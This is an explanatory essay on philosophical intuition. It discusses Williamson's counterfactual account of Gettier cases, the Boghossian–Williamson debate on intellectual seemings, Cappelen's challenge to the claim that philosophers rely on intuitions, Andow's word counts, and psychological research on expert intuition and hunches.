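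Borges replies that the principle leaves us unable to answer sceptics only if we apply it without restriction. In his example, Mary says she saw Smith steal a library book, and John suggests that it was Smith's twin brother, Jack. Mary supports her claim by saying that she was standing close to him, and that she has known the twins for years and can tell them apart. Borges thinks we care about evidence partly because it can settle doubts like John's, and concludes that some version of the principle must be right.

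This seems true, but it doesn't support falling back on claims about one's own mind. John already knows that Mary is inclined to think it was Smith, so telling him this would not answer his doubt. Similarly, a philosopher who thinks that Gettier's Smith does know will not learn much from hearing that other people are inclined to disagree, unless there is some reason to trust their inclinations.

Williamson's view has a drawback, though. He thinks that only true propositions are evidence, so the comprehension principle was never part of Frege's evidence, however obvious Frege found it, and Frege had no way of noticing this until Russell wrote to him. Someone who believes in seemings can say that Frege had some justification for the principle because it seemed true to him. But Williamson can consistently count Frege's inclination to accept the principle as evidence too, since he objects only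 to treating such facts as the evidence instead of facts about sets.

Williamson admits that he needs a reason to think people's beliefs tend to be true. He appeals to a principle about reference, the relation between our thoughts and what they are about. Roughly, our thoughts refer to whatever would give us the most knowledge. He does not accept evolutionary explanations because he thinks they assume what they should explain. He thinks the principle explains why the sceptic's stories do not justify scepticism, but not how we know anything in a particular case, such as Smith's.

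### What would be so if the story were true

Smith is imaginary, but people make ordinary judgments about imaginary situations all the time. A walker who sees a rock land on the path may think, "If it had fallen five seconds later, it would have hit me." Philosophers call such claims counterfactual conditionals. According to Williamson, we evaluate them by imagining that the first part is true and working out what else would be true, using reasoning, our expectations about how things go, and the judgments we would make if the situation were real. He thinks readers of Gettier do the same.

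*Intuitions as Garden-Variety Counterfactual Judgments* (2007), a Harvard seminar handout, puts his version of Gettier's argument in symbols. The first premise is still that someone could be in Smith's position. The second is now a counterfactual. Let S(x,p) mean that x stands to the proposition p as Smith stands to his conclusion about the coins, and read □→ as "if it were so that …, it would be so that …". Then the second premise is:

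∃x∃p S(x,p) □→ ∀x∀p(S(x,p) → (¬K(x,p) ∧ JTB(x,p)))

In words, if anyone were in Smith's position, then whoever was in it would have a justified true belief without knowledge.

The word "whoever" matters because the second premise is about whoever would be in Smith's position if someone were. It can therefore be true even though some possible people in that position have a friend in the personnel office and do know. Similarly, suppose that the monkeys have the weakest cage in a zoo, so that if an animal escaped, it would be a monkey. This does not mean that if Fred the elephant had escaped, he would have been a monkey.

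The first premise also turns into a counterfactual. On one of Williamson's definitions, a claim A is possible if and only if it is not the case that a contradiction would be true if A were true:

◇A ↔ ¬(A □→ ⊥)

Here ⊥ stands for any contradiction. So we can judge that someone could be in Smith's position by supposing that someone is and finding that no contradiction follows. Similarly, A is necessary if and only if a contradiction would be true if A were false. If this is right, then when a claim seems necessary to Bealer, which is his mark of a rational intuition, he may just be using the same capacity the walker uses in making a judgment about the rock.

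One objection is that the truth of the second premise depends on what happens in the world. Suppose some real applicant is in Smith's position but has a friend in the personnel office. Then it is false that whoever is in that position lacks knowledge, and Gettier's argument fails. Williamson replies that counterexamples often fail by accident and are easy to repair, here by adding that Smith has no such friend. The repaired story is enough to refute the old definition. But Williamson's account is less convincing as a description of what readers judge, because few of them would think that a stranger's friendships could make their verdict false.

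The handout also raises a more general objection to taking reassurance from the comparison with rocks. If you see some boys set fire to a cat and think that what they did was wrong, you are judging an actual event, so you are not using the capacity for counterfactuals. Yet anyone who distrusts our moral judgments about imaginary cases will distrust this one just as much. Similarly, someone who doubts that we know anything about God's nature will have no more confidence in claims that begin "If God existed".

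So a verdict on Gettier's story draws on at least two abilities, following out a supposition and telling whether a person in a given situation knows something. Williamson's wider thesis survives, because the second ability is ordinary too. Parents, teachers and detectives use it on real people, and he points out that Gettier could have made his argument with a real case. But a sceptic about the verdict will question the second ability. In some philosophical stories, such as those where one person splits into two, it is not even clear that the first premise is true.

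None of this rules out a special state. Someone might think through the supposition in imagination, using only ordinary abilities, and it might then intellectually seem to them that Smith doesn't know. Williamson gives two separate arguments that we should not believe such seemings exist.

### Are there mountains?

Some philosophical theories imply that there are no mountains. Their critics often call this highly counterintuitive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how Williamson uses the complaint:

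1. The critics are right to call it counterintuitive that there are no mountains.
2. If a claim is counterintuitive, its negation is intuitive.
3. So it is intuitive that there are mountains.
4. But on accounts that make intuition a special kind of seeming, presentation or push, "There are mountains" is not the content of an intuition.
5. So these accounts do not capture what philosophers call intuitive.

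Williamson concludes that a more permissive account, on which intuitions are beliefs or dispositions to believe, fits better, since we do believe that there are mountains.

Pust, in the encyclopedia, offers two replies. The first is that the critics are objecting to a different claim. A philosopher who denies that there are mountains can still accept that there is a great deal of rock in the Himalayas. The claim that strikes people as false may be that no arrangement of matter, however tall and rocky, would be enough to make a mountain. Its negation, that some arrangement would be enough, is about what is possible, so it can be the content of a rational intuition even on a strict account such as Bealer's.

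The second rejoinder is that "counterintuitive" here may just mean that we have extremely good grounds for believing the opposite. Some critics may mean only that, but people also use the word for claims they know to be true. It is counterintuitive that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, yet we have a proof of it and no good grounds for denying it. So the first rejoinder is better, though Williamson can look for other examples, since philosophers call many sorts of claim counterintuitive.

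Even if he finds them, the argument is about how philosophers use a word. The word "weed" covers many unrelated plants, but dandelions are still a real species. Similarly, philosophers might apply "intuitive" to anything common sense accepts, while some of those claims also produce a distinctive experience. The argument is a problem for anyone who says that philosophers *mean* such an experience when they talk of intuition, but it leaves open whether the experience exists.

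### Looking for the seeming

Williamson's other argument is that he has looked for the special state and cannot find it. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to throw a large man off a bridge. When Williamson considers whether this would be wrong, he finds only a disposition to judge that it would be, which he consciously holds back.

His disagreement with Boghossian is narrower than this suggests. According to Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, Williamson accepts that the claim seems true to us, and that its seeming true comes before our judgment and explains it. He just thinks that its seeming true is a conscious inclination to judge. The two of them therefore describe the sequence differently:

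- Williamson: story → inclination to judge → judgment
- Boghossian: story → intuition → inclination to judge → judgment

If introspection does not reveal the extra stage, Boghossian might still posit it, as psychologists posit unconscious desires to explain behaviour. Williamson argues that this would not help, because Boghossian is an internalist about justification. In the sense relevant here, that means any difference in what a person is justified in believing must correspond to a difference they are conscious of, so a state that we could only posit would make no difference to justification.

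Boghossian answers that some states are conscious even though we may need a theory to find them. We notice a pain without looking for it. But the philosopher G. E. Moore observed that when we try to introspect the sensation of blue, we seem to find only the blue. He thought we could still pick out the sensation if we looked carefully and knew it was there. Boghossian says that we believe in judgments partly because they help to explain what people do, and that we can easily find them in ourselves once we know what to look for. He thinks intellectual seemings are also conscious states of this kind.

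Chudnoff and Koksvik both describe what someone like Williamson should look for, but their descriptions differ. Koksvik describes a push to believe, together with a sense that the matter is objective. If Williamson finds a push, he can fairly say that it is the conscious inclination he has already reported. Chudnoff describes a seeming awareness of what makes the claim true. That would be something new, but Bengson, who also believes in a distinctive state, doubts that people have any such awareness in Gettier cases. So the defenders of a distinctive state don't agree on what Williamson should look for in the Gettier case he says he has examined.

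Boghossian tries to show that there is a seeming by contrasting us with Norman, a character of Laurence BonJour's who is clairvoyant but does not know it. Norman finds himself inclined to believe that the President is in New York, and he has no idea why. Boghossian argues that if Williamson were right, our inclination to judge that Smith doesn't know would also feel as if it had no apparent source. Instead, he says, it feels like a response to its seeming true that Smith doesn't know.

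But Gettier's readers also differ from Norman in having just read a story. Their inclination may feel like a response to it, while Norman has nothing similar to respond to. A closer comparison would be with a reader who follows the story but has the inclination only because a hypnotist planted it. Boghossian would presumably expect this inclination to feel groundless. Williamson could expect the same, since it would not come from thinking about Smith, so the comparison might not decide between the two philosophers' views.

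Boghossian also argues that inclinations to judge generally disappear when people discover that they were wrong, apart from a few very basic ones, such as the inclination to believe that there is an external world. Once he knows that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal, he says, he loses all inclination to judge that they are not, though they still look unequal. The comprehension principle still seems true to people who know that it is false, so he concludes that its seeming true cannot be an inclination to judge.

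This is a better argument, but its premise about inclinations is doubtful. In Boghossian and Williamson's *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again* (2020), Williamson describes a novice in mathematics who only gradually stops being tempted by a kind of mistake. Most people who have learned a subject will remember being drawn to an error after they knew it was one. Boghossian is similarly still tempted to think that there are more whole numbers than even ones. He could call this temptation a seeming rather than an inclination, but then it is unclear what observation would distinguish the two. Slips might distinguish them. If set theorists to whom the comprehension principle still seems true never relied on it by accident, even when tired or hurried, they would be less like the novice and more like people looking at the Müller-Lyer lines.

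### How much does not finding it show?

Failing to find something is evidence that it is absent only to the extent that one would probably have found it if it had been there. The weight of Williamson's report therefore depends on a ratio:

P(he finds nothing | there is no seeming) ÷ P(he finds nothing | there is a seeming)

If he reported having no headache, we should believe him, because he would almost never say that if he had one. But if seemings are as easy to miss as Moore's sensation of blue, he may be nearly as likely to report having none when he has them as when he doesn't. The ratio of those two probabilities would then be close to 1, and his report would be almost no evidence that he lacks them.

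When Williamson made his report in 2007, one could reasonably suspect that he had missed something. By 2020 he had read Boghossian's description of what to look for and still could not find it, and he suggested that he was not unusual in this. This gives his report more weight, because a careful person is less likely to miss something when he knows what to look for.

Reports of intellectual seemings may also be unreliable, since someone who has a theory of such seemings may describe an inclination as a seeming because the theory leads them to expect one. Williamson and Boghossian both say that the claim about the footbridge seems true to them, so they may be having the same experience and classifying it differently. They probably can't tell by introspection whether the claim's seeming true is an inclination or the cause of one, because people are not obviously good at introspecting what causes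 what in their own minds.

They may also both be right about themselves. Some people say they have no mental images, and we do not usually conclude that nobody has them. But if Williamson has no intellectual seemings, he reaches the usual verdict on Smith without one, so nobody needs a seeming to reach it. A defender of seemings would then have to say either that Williamson does not have the intuition about Smith or that intuitions need not be seemings.

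The dispute supports one part of Williamson's position. Whether people have an intellectual seeming when they think about Smith is at least as controversial as whether Smith knows, so falling back on facts about their own minds doesn't give philosophers the uncontested evidence it was supposed to.

### What would be left of the word?

Williamson recommended in 2004 that philosophers stop talking about intuition, because such talk hides the fact that people can always contest evidence in philosophy. If his explanation of the word is right, calling a judgment an intuition shows that someone is contesting it, not that it is a distinct kind of mental state. The judgment that there are mountains would then be an intuition in a seminar where someone has denied it, and an ordinary observation on a walking holiday. Someone who looks out of a window and sees rain would have no intuition that it is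 raining if nobody doubted it. A mother's judgment that her son is innocent may come from an ordinary ability to judge people she knows well, and her friends may start calling it an intuition when the police disagree with her.

The word "intuition" could still have a more stable use, for judgments whose grounds the person cannot state. The mother cannot say what her sense of her son's innocence rests on, and Devitt's palaeontologist cannot say how she recognises a jawbone, whereas the person at the window can say that she sees the rain. Calling a judgment an intuition would then usefully warn a doubter that there is no argument to examine and that the judgment has to be checked some other way, perhaps by looking at how often the person has been right before.

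In later work, Williamson traces many such judgments to heuristics, quick rules of thumb that are reliable enough to be useful and that people can follow without knowing it. In an example from Williamson (2023), *Heuristics*, a man whistles at Mary in London, and she takes a step towards him and slaps him. Readers assume that she was still in London when she slapped him, although the story doesn't say so, because they rely on the rule that small changes don't matter. The rule is nearly always right about single steps, but it also leads people to accept that removing one grain never turns a dune into something else, which results in the paradox that a single grain is still a dune. Williamson remarks that a philosopher who does not recognise the output of a heuristic may call it an intuition for want of a better category.

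Such an explanation is more useful than the label. Once we know which rule is behind the claim about dunes, we know that it is least trustworthy near a boundary. It would be odd to say that the claim then stops being an intuition, though, because it may appeal to us just as much as before. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson summarizes the book and says that judgments from unconscious heuristics often feel "primitively compelling" to people who don't know their source. That feeling is close to the push that Koksvik describes. Williamson can accept it as long as it belongs to the judgment, or to the inclination to make the judgment, and is not a further state that comes first.

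## What are philosophers doing when they say "intuitively"?

Williamson's explanation of the word "intuition" is partly a claim about what philosophers do, so one way to test it is to examine their writing. Herman Cappelen did this in his 2012 book *Philosophy without Intuitions*. He argues against a thesis he calls Centrality, that contemporary analytic philosophers rely on intuitions as evidence for their theories. (Analytic philosophy is the mainly English-speaking tradition to which Gettier, Lewis and Williamson belong.) Most writers on philosophical method take Centrality for granted, but Cappelen complains in *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions* that nobody had argued for it in detail. If someone said that philosophers tend to eat carrots while writing about thought experiments, he remarks, we would want evidence that they did before we worried about the effects.

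Cappelen considers two reasons for believing Centrality. One is that philosophers keep using the word "intuition". The other is that they seem to argue from intuitions whether or not they use the word.

### What the word does

According to Malmgren's (2013) review of *Philosophy Without Intuitions*, Cappelen finds at least three uses of "intuitively". A philosopher who writes "intuitively, p" may be hedging, as people do when they say "I think". They may mean that p is pre-theoretic, so that one can accept it without taking sides on the question under discussion. Or they may mean that p is what someone would say without thinking very carefully. Cappelen argues that none of these uses identifies a source of evidence. For example, if I say "I think the shop is shut", I am not using the fact that I think so as evidence that the shop is shut.

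Malmgren finds this part of the book unimportant, because nobody supposed that the meaning of "intuition" makes intuitions evidence. Whether philosophers treat something as evidence depends on what they do with it, such as whether they give up a theory because of it. Using "intuitively" to hedge also leaves open what mental state the writer is in. Someone who says "I think the shop is shut" is hedging but also has a belief about the shop.

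The most awkward text for Cappelen is *Naming and Necessity*, a book of Saul Kripke's 1970 lectures. Kripke defended the idea that a thing has some properties necessarily and others contingently, however we describe it. Some philosophers thought this was a philosopher's notion "with no intuitive content". Kripke disagreed, and said he considered intuitive content "very heavy evidence in favor of anything". Cappelen reports that Bengson takes this as a sign that Kripke relied on intuitions as evidence. Boghossian (2014), in *Philosophy without Intuitions?*, reads it the same way, and notes that Kripke writes as though it were already well known that philosophers appeal to intuitions.

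Cappelen points to the sentences just before, where Kripke denies that the notion "means nothing to the ordinary man". Cappelen concludes that, for Kripke, a notion has intuitive content if it means something to people before they start theorizing. On this reading, Kripke is saying that a notion's making sense to ordinary people is very strong evidence that it makes sense. The reading fits the fact that Kripke is talking about a notion, which cannot be true or false, and so cannot seem true either. But it doesn't fit the phrase "in favor of anything" very well. Cappelen admits this, though he points out that Kripke was speaking rather than writing, and says that the view that no evidence could be stronger than an inclination to believe or an intellectual seeming would be extreme.

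Kripke also says that we have a "direct intuition" that names are rigid, or roughly, that a name refers to the same thing in every possible situation we use it to talk about. Cappelen takes him to mean that we believe this before theorizing, and agrees that Kripke gives such beliefs some weight. So the two sides agree that Kripke tests theories against what people already think. That counts as relying on intuitions if intuitions are simply opinions, as Lewis held, but the text does not show that Kripke relied on intuitions if they are Bealer's seemings.

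### Looking for intuitions in an argument

People can rely on their eyesight without using the word "see", so Cappelen also examined well-known thought experiments for signs of intuitions. He took three features from the theories of intuition he had read:

1. An intuitive judgment has a special feel.
2. It justifies other claims but needs no justification itself. Cappelen calls this feature Rock.
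3. It rests solely on the person's competence with the concepts involved.

He looked for any of the three, since theorists disagree about which matter. His main test for Rock was whether an author gives arguments for a verdict and relies on them, because an author who does so is probably treating the verdict as needing support. He found no convincing sign of any of them.

Cappelen's treatment of another of Kripke's examples illustrates how he thinks people reach such verdicts. Kripke opposed the theory that a name refers to whoever uniquely fits the speaker's description of its bearer. He imagines a man in the street who can only say that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something". This description fits thousands of people, but Kripke thinks the man still uses "Feynman" as a name for Feynman.

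Most readers agree, and Cappelen thinks they do so because they already know an enormous amount about names. For example, when he tells people that his daughter is called Nora, they can use the name to talk about her. Nobody could list everything they know of this kind, but it puts them in a position to know that the man is talking about Feynman. If asked why they think so, they can offer partial arguments. They can say that the case resembles many others in which someone refers to a person by name, or that people would blame the man for saying false things about Feynman, so he must be talking about Feynman. An opponent can reply to such arguments, perhaps by denying that whom we blame shows whom a name refers to.

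On this account, the verdict need not come with any special feeling. It draws on experience of how people talk, so it does not rest on conceptual competence alone. It has support, though that support is hard to state.

Cappelen calls this Socratic knowledge, a term he takes from Weatherson's *Centrality and Marginalisation* (2014). Weatherson says a person has Socratic knowledge that p if they would come to know p when asked to consider it in the right way, without the asking being their evidence. His examples include Gettier's cases, which many people recognise at once as counterexamples to the old definition of knowledge. Weatherson agrees that intuitions have no special feel and do not come from conceptual competence alone, but he thinks that quick judgments that need no justification play some role in philosophy. Cappelen sees no sign that philosophers prefer quick judgments. Kripke thought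 hard about his cases and expected his audience to do the same.

Socratic knowledge could also explain the mother's sense that her son is innocent, if he is, because she knows far more about him than she could put into words. But it cannot explain the appeal of the comprehension principle, which Frege could not have known because it is false. Cappelen accepts that philosophers treat this principle as a model of what is intuitive, and thinks nothing justifies it. Calling the principle pre-theoretic describes what people thought before Russell's proof, but it still seems true to Bealer.

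### Do arguments support the verdicts?

Max Deutsch has also denied that philosophers use intuitions as evidence. As Andow summarises his view, a counterexample has to be genuine but need not be intuitive. If someone finds it unconvincing, philosophers should give them reasons to accept it. Gettier gave one when he pointed out that the coins in Smith's own pocket made Smith's belief true.

But a critic could ask why this is a good reason. It assumes that people don't know something if their evidence has so little to do with what makes their belief true. Most people who accept that assumption probably do so because of cases like Smith's. Andow thinks Deutsch would not really deny that we ultimately need some sort of intuition to recognise a counterexample. Cappelen grants that justification may have to stop somewhere, but denies that it stops at verdicts about famous cases.

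Boghossian thinks it does stop there in a case by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam was attacking the view that what a speaker means depends only on facts about that individual, and that meaning determines what a word applies to. He imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact double, Toscar, on Twin Earth. Neither knows any chemistry. Putnam judges that Oscar's word "water" applies to H₂O but not XYZ, while Toscar's applies to XYZ but not H₂O. If so, two speakers who are exactly alike can use the same word for different things, and the view is false.

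Boghossian asks what justifies the verdict:

1. Putnam cannot observe that it is true.
2. If he infers it from beliefs that rest on experience, they must be beliefs about what words apply to.
3. But the accepted theory about this implies the opposite verdict.
4. Putnam offers no other premises. He describes the case and draws his conclusion.
5. So he must be assuming that the verdict has justification from some other source.

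The weak point is the move from the third step to the conclusion, because a person's beliefs about words may go well beyond the theory they officially accept. Cappelen says that someone may endorse a theory of names that conflicts with Kripke's account and still know enough about names to see that Kripke's account is right. Putnam's readers probably know that fool's gold is not gold, even if it once fooled everyone in a mining town. They could reason from this to the verdict on Oscar without noticing. Boghossian shows that Putnam gave no argument for his verdict, but Putnam's readers may still have had unstated reasons for agreeing with it.

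David Chalmers has defended Centrality with a much thinner idea of intuition, which Cappelen discusses in his replies to critics. For Chalmers, an intuitive claim is roughly one that has some justification that does not come from inference, perception or the like. Cappelen objects that this says too little about what an intuition is, because something positive has to be present too. His lack of evidence about whether Tottenham is bigger than Oxford does not make it intuitive that Tottenham is bigger. Chalmers suggests that an intuitive claim also seems obviously true, but Cappelen points out that this brings back something like the special feel. The objection is a good one, and it supports people like Bealer, who think an account of intuition has to describe how a claim strikes someone, not only rule out certain grounds for it.

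### What a text can leave out

Reviewers disagree about whether Cappelen denies that intuitions exist. Malmgren takes him to conclude that there are none, while Boghossian takes him to say only that philosophers don't rely on them. Cappelen's own summary is about what philosophers rely on, but he also doubts there are any "intellectual appearances" distinct from familiar states such as inclinations to believe.

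According to Cappelen, Bengson argues that an intuition and an argument can support the same claim. An argument might strengthen an intuition, explain it or lead someone to have it. Gettier could then have had both an intuition that Smith doesn't know and a reason for thinking so. Cappelen agrees that this is possible but wants evidence that it happens. That is a fair demand to make of someone who says that philosophers use intuitions as evidence, but it is less fair as a test of whether philosophers have intuitions. Historians see the documents they cite but seldom mention in their articles that they did. Likewise, if it vividly seemed true to Gettier that Smith doesn't know, he would have had little reason to describe that experience.

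Malmgren makes a related objection. She thinks Cappelen gives us reason to doubt the main theories of intuition, but not to doubt that intuitions exist. It is controversial whether intuitions have a special feel or the other features, so the absence of these features may only mean that theorists have described intuitions badly. Malmgren would identify intuitions by pointing to clear examples, such as the judgment someone makes on first reading Gettier. She also roughly defines an intuition as an occurrent belief, or something close to one, about whether the properties under discussion are present in an imaginary case. On this definition, people cannot easily tell why they made the judgment or what justifies it, and they treat it as evidence for or against a theory.

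The Feynman verdict seems to meet Malmgren's definition, because Cappelen says that readers' justification for it is not transparent to them. He and Malmgren therefore disagree less about how readers reach such verdicts than about whether to call them intuitions. But her definition picks out judgments partly by their role in testing theories. It excludes the judgment of the person at the window, who can say why she thinks it is raining, and apparently also Bealer's case, since he has nothing close to a belief in the comprehension principle.

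Ichikawa (2015), in *Intuitive Evidence and Experimental Philosophy*, argues for a conclusion like Cappelen's without relying on texts. In his example, Natasha can checkmate Boris in one move. Bullwinkle, a beginner who knows the rules, is wearing a blindfold. When it slips, he sees where every piece is but doesn't notice the winning move. Ichikawa thinks Bullwinkle now has conclusive evidence that Natasha can win, although it does not strike him that she can. If he became a better player, the move would strike him immediately, but only because he reasoned better, not because he had new evidence. Ichikawa thinks that intuitions about logic and arithmetic add no evidence either. A defender of intuitions could reply that Bullwinkle can't use his evidence until the move becomes apparent to him, and that an intuition might make it apparent.

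People who say that intuitions are not evidence also have to explain some common habits. Philosophers abandon theories because of imaginary cases, introduce problems by pointing out that two intuitive claims conflict, and refuse to argue for some claims they find intuitive. They also try to show that their theories respect what their audience finds intuitive, and they count it against a theory if its consequences are counterintuitive.

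Philosophers may have these habits because they help people understand each other. Someone with an unfamiliar idea has to start from what the listener already thinks, even if they have no wish to persuade. This explains well why philosophers use intuitive claims to introduce a problem, but less well why they count counterintuitive consequences against a theory, since a theory can be hard to explain and still be true. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux's appeal to shared inclinations explains the second habit better.

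### Counting the word

Cappelen suspects that "intuition" spread among philosophers like a verbal virus. To check how far it spread, Andow (2015), in *How "Intuition" Exploded*, searched English-language research articles in JSTOR, a large database of academic journals, for seven words, including "intuition", "intuitively" and "counter-intuitive". He then calculated the percentage of articles from each decade that contained at least one of them.

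| Articles | 1900s | 1950s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Philosophical Review* | 29.5% | 31.2% | 86.0% |
| *Mind* | 32.5% | 25.9% | 67.2% |
| All philosophy | 21.7% | 32.7% | 53.6% |
| Finance | 7.2% | 10.1% | 47.0% |
| Economics | 6.7% | 13.2% | 34.5% |
| All disciplines | 2.6% | 8.3% | 18.3% |

Philosophers use these words more than other academics, and the rise since the 1950s has been especially steep in *Mind* and *Philosophical Review*, two leading analytic journals. But the words have also become more common in most of academia, in fiction and in *TIME* magazine. Andow concludes that the cause of the rise was mostly not specific to philosophy. Finance, history and music scholars are unlikely to have all adopted a new method at the same time, so he thinks the increase gives no reason to suspect that philosophers did.

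The count has limits, some of which Andow points out. An article counts the same whether it uses one of the words once or fifty times. Longer articles also have more chances to use one, though articles would have to be about seven times longer to explain the whole increase. The search also cannot distinguish between different uses of the words. Some early philosophy articles may have used the word only to discuss Kant, who meant something different by it. An economist who says "the intuition behind the model is" usually goes on to explain the model informally, without reporting any state of mind.

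The figures are therefore very weak evidence about whether intuitions are a distinct state. People could have had intellectual seemings for centuries before a word for them became fashionable, and the word could have spread even if no such state exists. The figures do count against the idea that philosophers only recently began to talk about intuitions, since nearly a third of the articles in *Mind* in the 1900s contained one of the words.

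### Asking philosophers

Kuntz and Kuntz (2011), in *Surveying Philosophers About Philosophical Intuition*, surveyed 282 philosophers from several parts of the world, with varied backgrounds and specialisms. The philosophers did not agree on a single account of intuition, but they did distinguish between using intuitions to come up with a theory and using them to test one. Kuntz and Kuntz report a preference for using them to come up with theories. This fits Cappelen's view quite well, because a hint that leads someone to a theory need not be evidence for it.

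But a survey like this collects opinions about intuitions, and philosophers may be wrong about their own practice. Cappelen points out that people who are good at something can have many false beliefs about how they do it. The philosophers' disagreement also does not show that they were talking about different states. Before modern chemistry, people disagreed about what gold was, even when they were all holding samples of the same metal. Similarly, Williamson and Boghossian may be in the same kind of mental state when they think about the footbridge, even though they disagree about what that state is.

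## How does an intuition differ from a hunch or a feeling of rightness?

Outside philosophy, "intuition" often means a hunch. As Greve (2018) notes in *Skill and Scepticism*, the Collins English Dictionary gives "a hunch or unjustified belief" as one of the word's meanings, and people often say that nurses, firefighters and chess players have good intuitions. Bealer insisted that intuitions are not hunches. But a hunch, like an intuition, comes to mind without conscious inference, so anyone who thinks that readers of Gettier's cases have something other than a hunch has to say what the difference is.

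### Experts who cannot say how they know

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how the commanders of firefighting crews make decisions. Commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two because there was no time to consider more. The commanders imagined carrying out their plan, changed it if they foresaw a problem, and looked for another only if they couldn't fix it. They could do this because they had seen and imagined so many fires that they recognised what was happening, and a sensible plan came to mind as they did.

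Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe a similar study of nurses who care for newborn babies. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before its blood tests came back positive, but could not at first say how. Researchers asked them about particular babies in detail and pieced together the signs they had noticed. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the signs to train new nurses.

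The psychologist Herbert Simon, who studied chess masters, thought that all skilled intuition works like this. He and William Chase estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces at sight. Simon wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," and Kahneman and Klein agree. On this view, a nurse recognises a sick baby much as a small child recognises a dog, without being able to list the features that make it one.

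Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgment. As a young army psychologist in Israel, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure that he understood each candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

Kahneman and Klein, who had expected to disagree, concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment contains reliable cues and the expert has had a good opportunity to learn them, which takes long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and nursing usually meet both conditions. Predicting the price of a particular share does not, because the price would already reflect any public information that predicted it. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor often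 had the intuition that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and he was often right because he spread the disease himself by examining patients' tongues without washing his hands in between.

According to Kahneman and Klein, a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it reflects skill, and people usually can't tell where the judgment came from.

It is hard to apply these conditions to the verdict on Smith. Devitt thinks the verdict draws on long experience. Everyday life offers feedback on who knows things, since people who claim knowledge they lack often turn out to be wrong. But Smith turns out to be right, so this kind of feedback would not have taught anyone that people in his position lack knowledge. The mother who senses that her son is innocent has years of experience of him, but she may never have had to judge whether he had committed a crime. Kahneman and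 Klein find that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, and something similar may be true of parents.

### Two experiments on hunches

Psychologists can also produce hunches in a laboratory. The words SALT, DEEP and FOAM all go with SEA, while DREAM, BALL and BOOK have no obvious word in common. In experiments that Kenneth Bowers and colleagues published in 1990, people saw two sets of three words at a time, and only one of the sets had a linking word. They tried to find the word, and if they couldn't, they had to say which set had one. They chose correctly more often than they would have by chance.

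*Intuitive decision making as a gradual process* reports a later experiment with single sets of words, in which people judged 74.7% of the linked sets to be linked. They said they knew the linking word for 31.2% of all the linked sets, and said they did not know it for another 43.4% that they judged to be linked. If we leave out the sets whose word they claimed to know, they judged about 63% of the remaining linked sets to be linked (43.4 ÷ 68.8), compared with at most 49% of the unlinked sets. The difference is real but modest, and they were often wrong.

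Bowers thought such a hunch is an early stage of finding the answer. The three words activate related ideas in memory, and this activation guides the person's choice before it is strong enough to bring SEA to mind. Zander, Öllinger and Volz (2016), in *Intuition and Insight*, call the later stage, in which the answer becomes conscious, a form of insight. But some insights seem to come without a hunch. In one study they describe, people rated how close they felt to solving a problem. The ratings predicted success with algebra, where people work towards the answer in steps, but not with puzzles whose solution comes suddenly.

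The other famous experiment used a card game. Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, gave people $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards. Every card from two of the decks won $100, and every card from the other two won $50. But some cards carried a penalty, and the penalties in the $100 decks were so large that anyone who kept choosing from them lost money overall. The experimenters stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every 10 more, to ask the players what they knew and felt about the game.

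Before the ten healthy players could say that any deck was worse than another, they began to favour the good decks and to sweat slightly when about to reach for a bad one. By about the fiftieth card, all ten reported a hunch that the $100 decks were riskier. By about the eightieth, seven could explain why. The other three never could, but they still chose well. Six patients with damage to the front of the brain did not sweat in advance and reported no hunch. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

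Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious bodily signals guide people's choices before conscious knowledge does. Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in 2004. They repeated the game but replaced the open questions with specific ones, such as how good each deck was on a numerical scale and how much a player should expect to win or lose from it. Players who chose well nearly always gave answers that justified their choices. People asked only what they know may not mention a suspicion they can't defend, so the original questions probably missed much of what the players knew.

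This matters for any account that defines a hunch as something a person has without knowing why. A card player with a hunch may know a good deal about why they have it, even if they cannot yet state a rule. The objection applies less to the word experiments, because a person has either thought of the word SEA or not, although someone might have thought vaguely of water.

### Comparing a hunch with the verdict on Smith

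The card player at the fiftieth card and the reader who has just finished Gettier's story seem to differ in four ways:

| | The card player's hunch | The verdict on Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Tentative, and grows with each loss | Usually high straight away |
| Subject matter | Four particular decks of cards | What it takes to know something |
| What could settle the matter | Turning over more cards | Apparently no observation |
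| How the claim strikes the person | As likely | As true |

These differences probably don't always hold, since Nimtz lists "informed hunches" among the things that philosophers themselves call intuitions. Confidence is the least reliable difference. A nurse or a fire commander may be sure enough of a hunch to act on it at once, while many people are unsure of their intuitions about the more outlandish thought experiments.

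Subject matter doesn't distinguish intuitions from hunches, as Hunt's "hunches" showed, and some hunches can be settled without further observation. Someone who senses that SALT, DEEP and FOAM belong together can confirm it by thinking of SEA, which goes with all three.

The last row is more promising. Someone who has tried a few even numbers can have a hunch that Goldbach's conjecture is true, even though it doesn't seem true to them in the way the comprehension principle does. But perhaps the difference is in the claim and not in the kind of state. It may seem true to the card player that the $100 decks are *probably* worse, and then the hunch is just an intuition about what is probable. This description seems too sophisticated for someone who merely feels wary of a deck, but it may be right for the player who says "I think those two are riskier."

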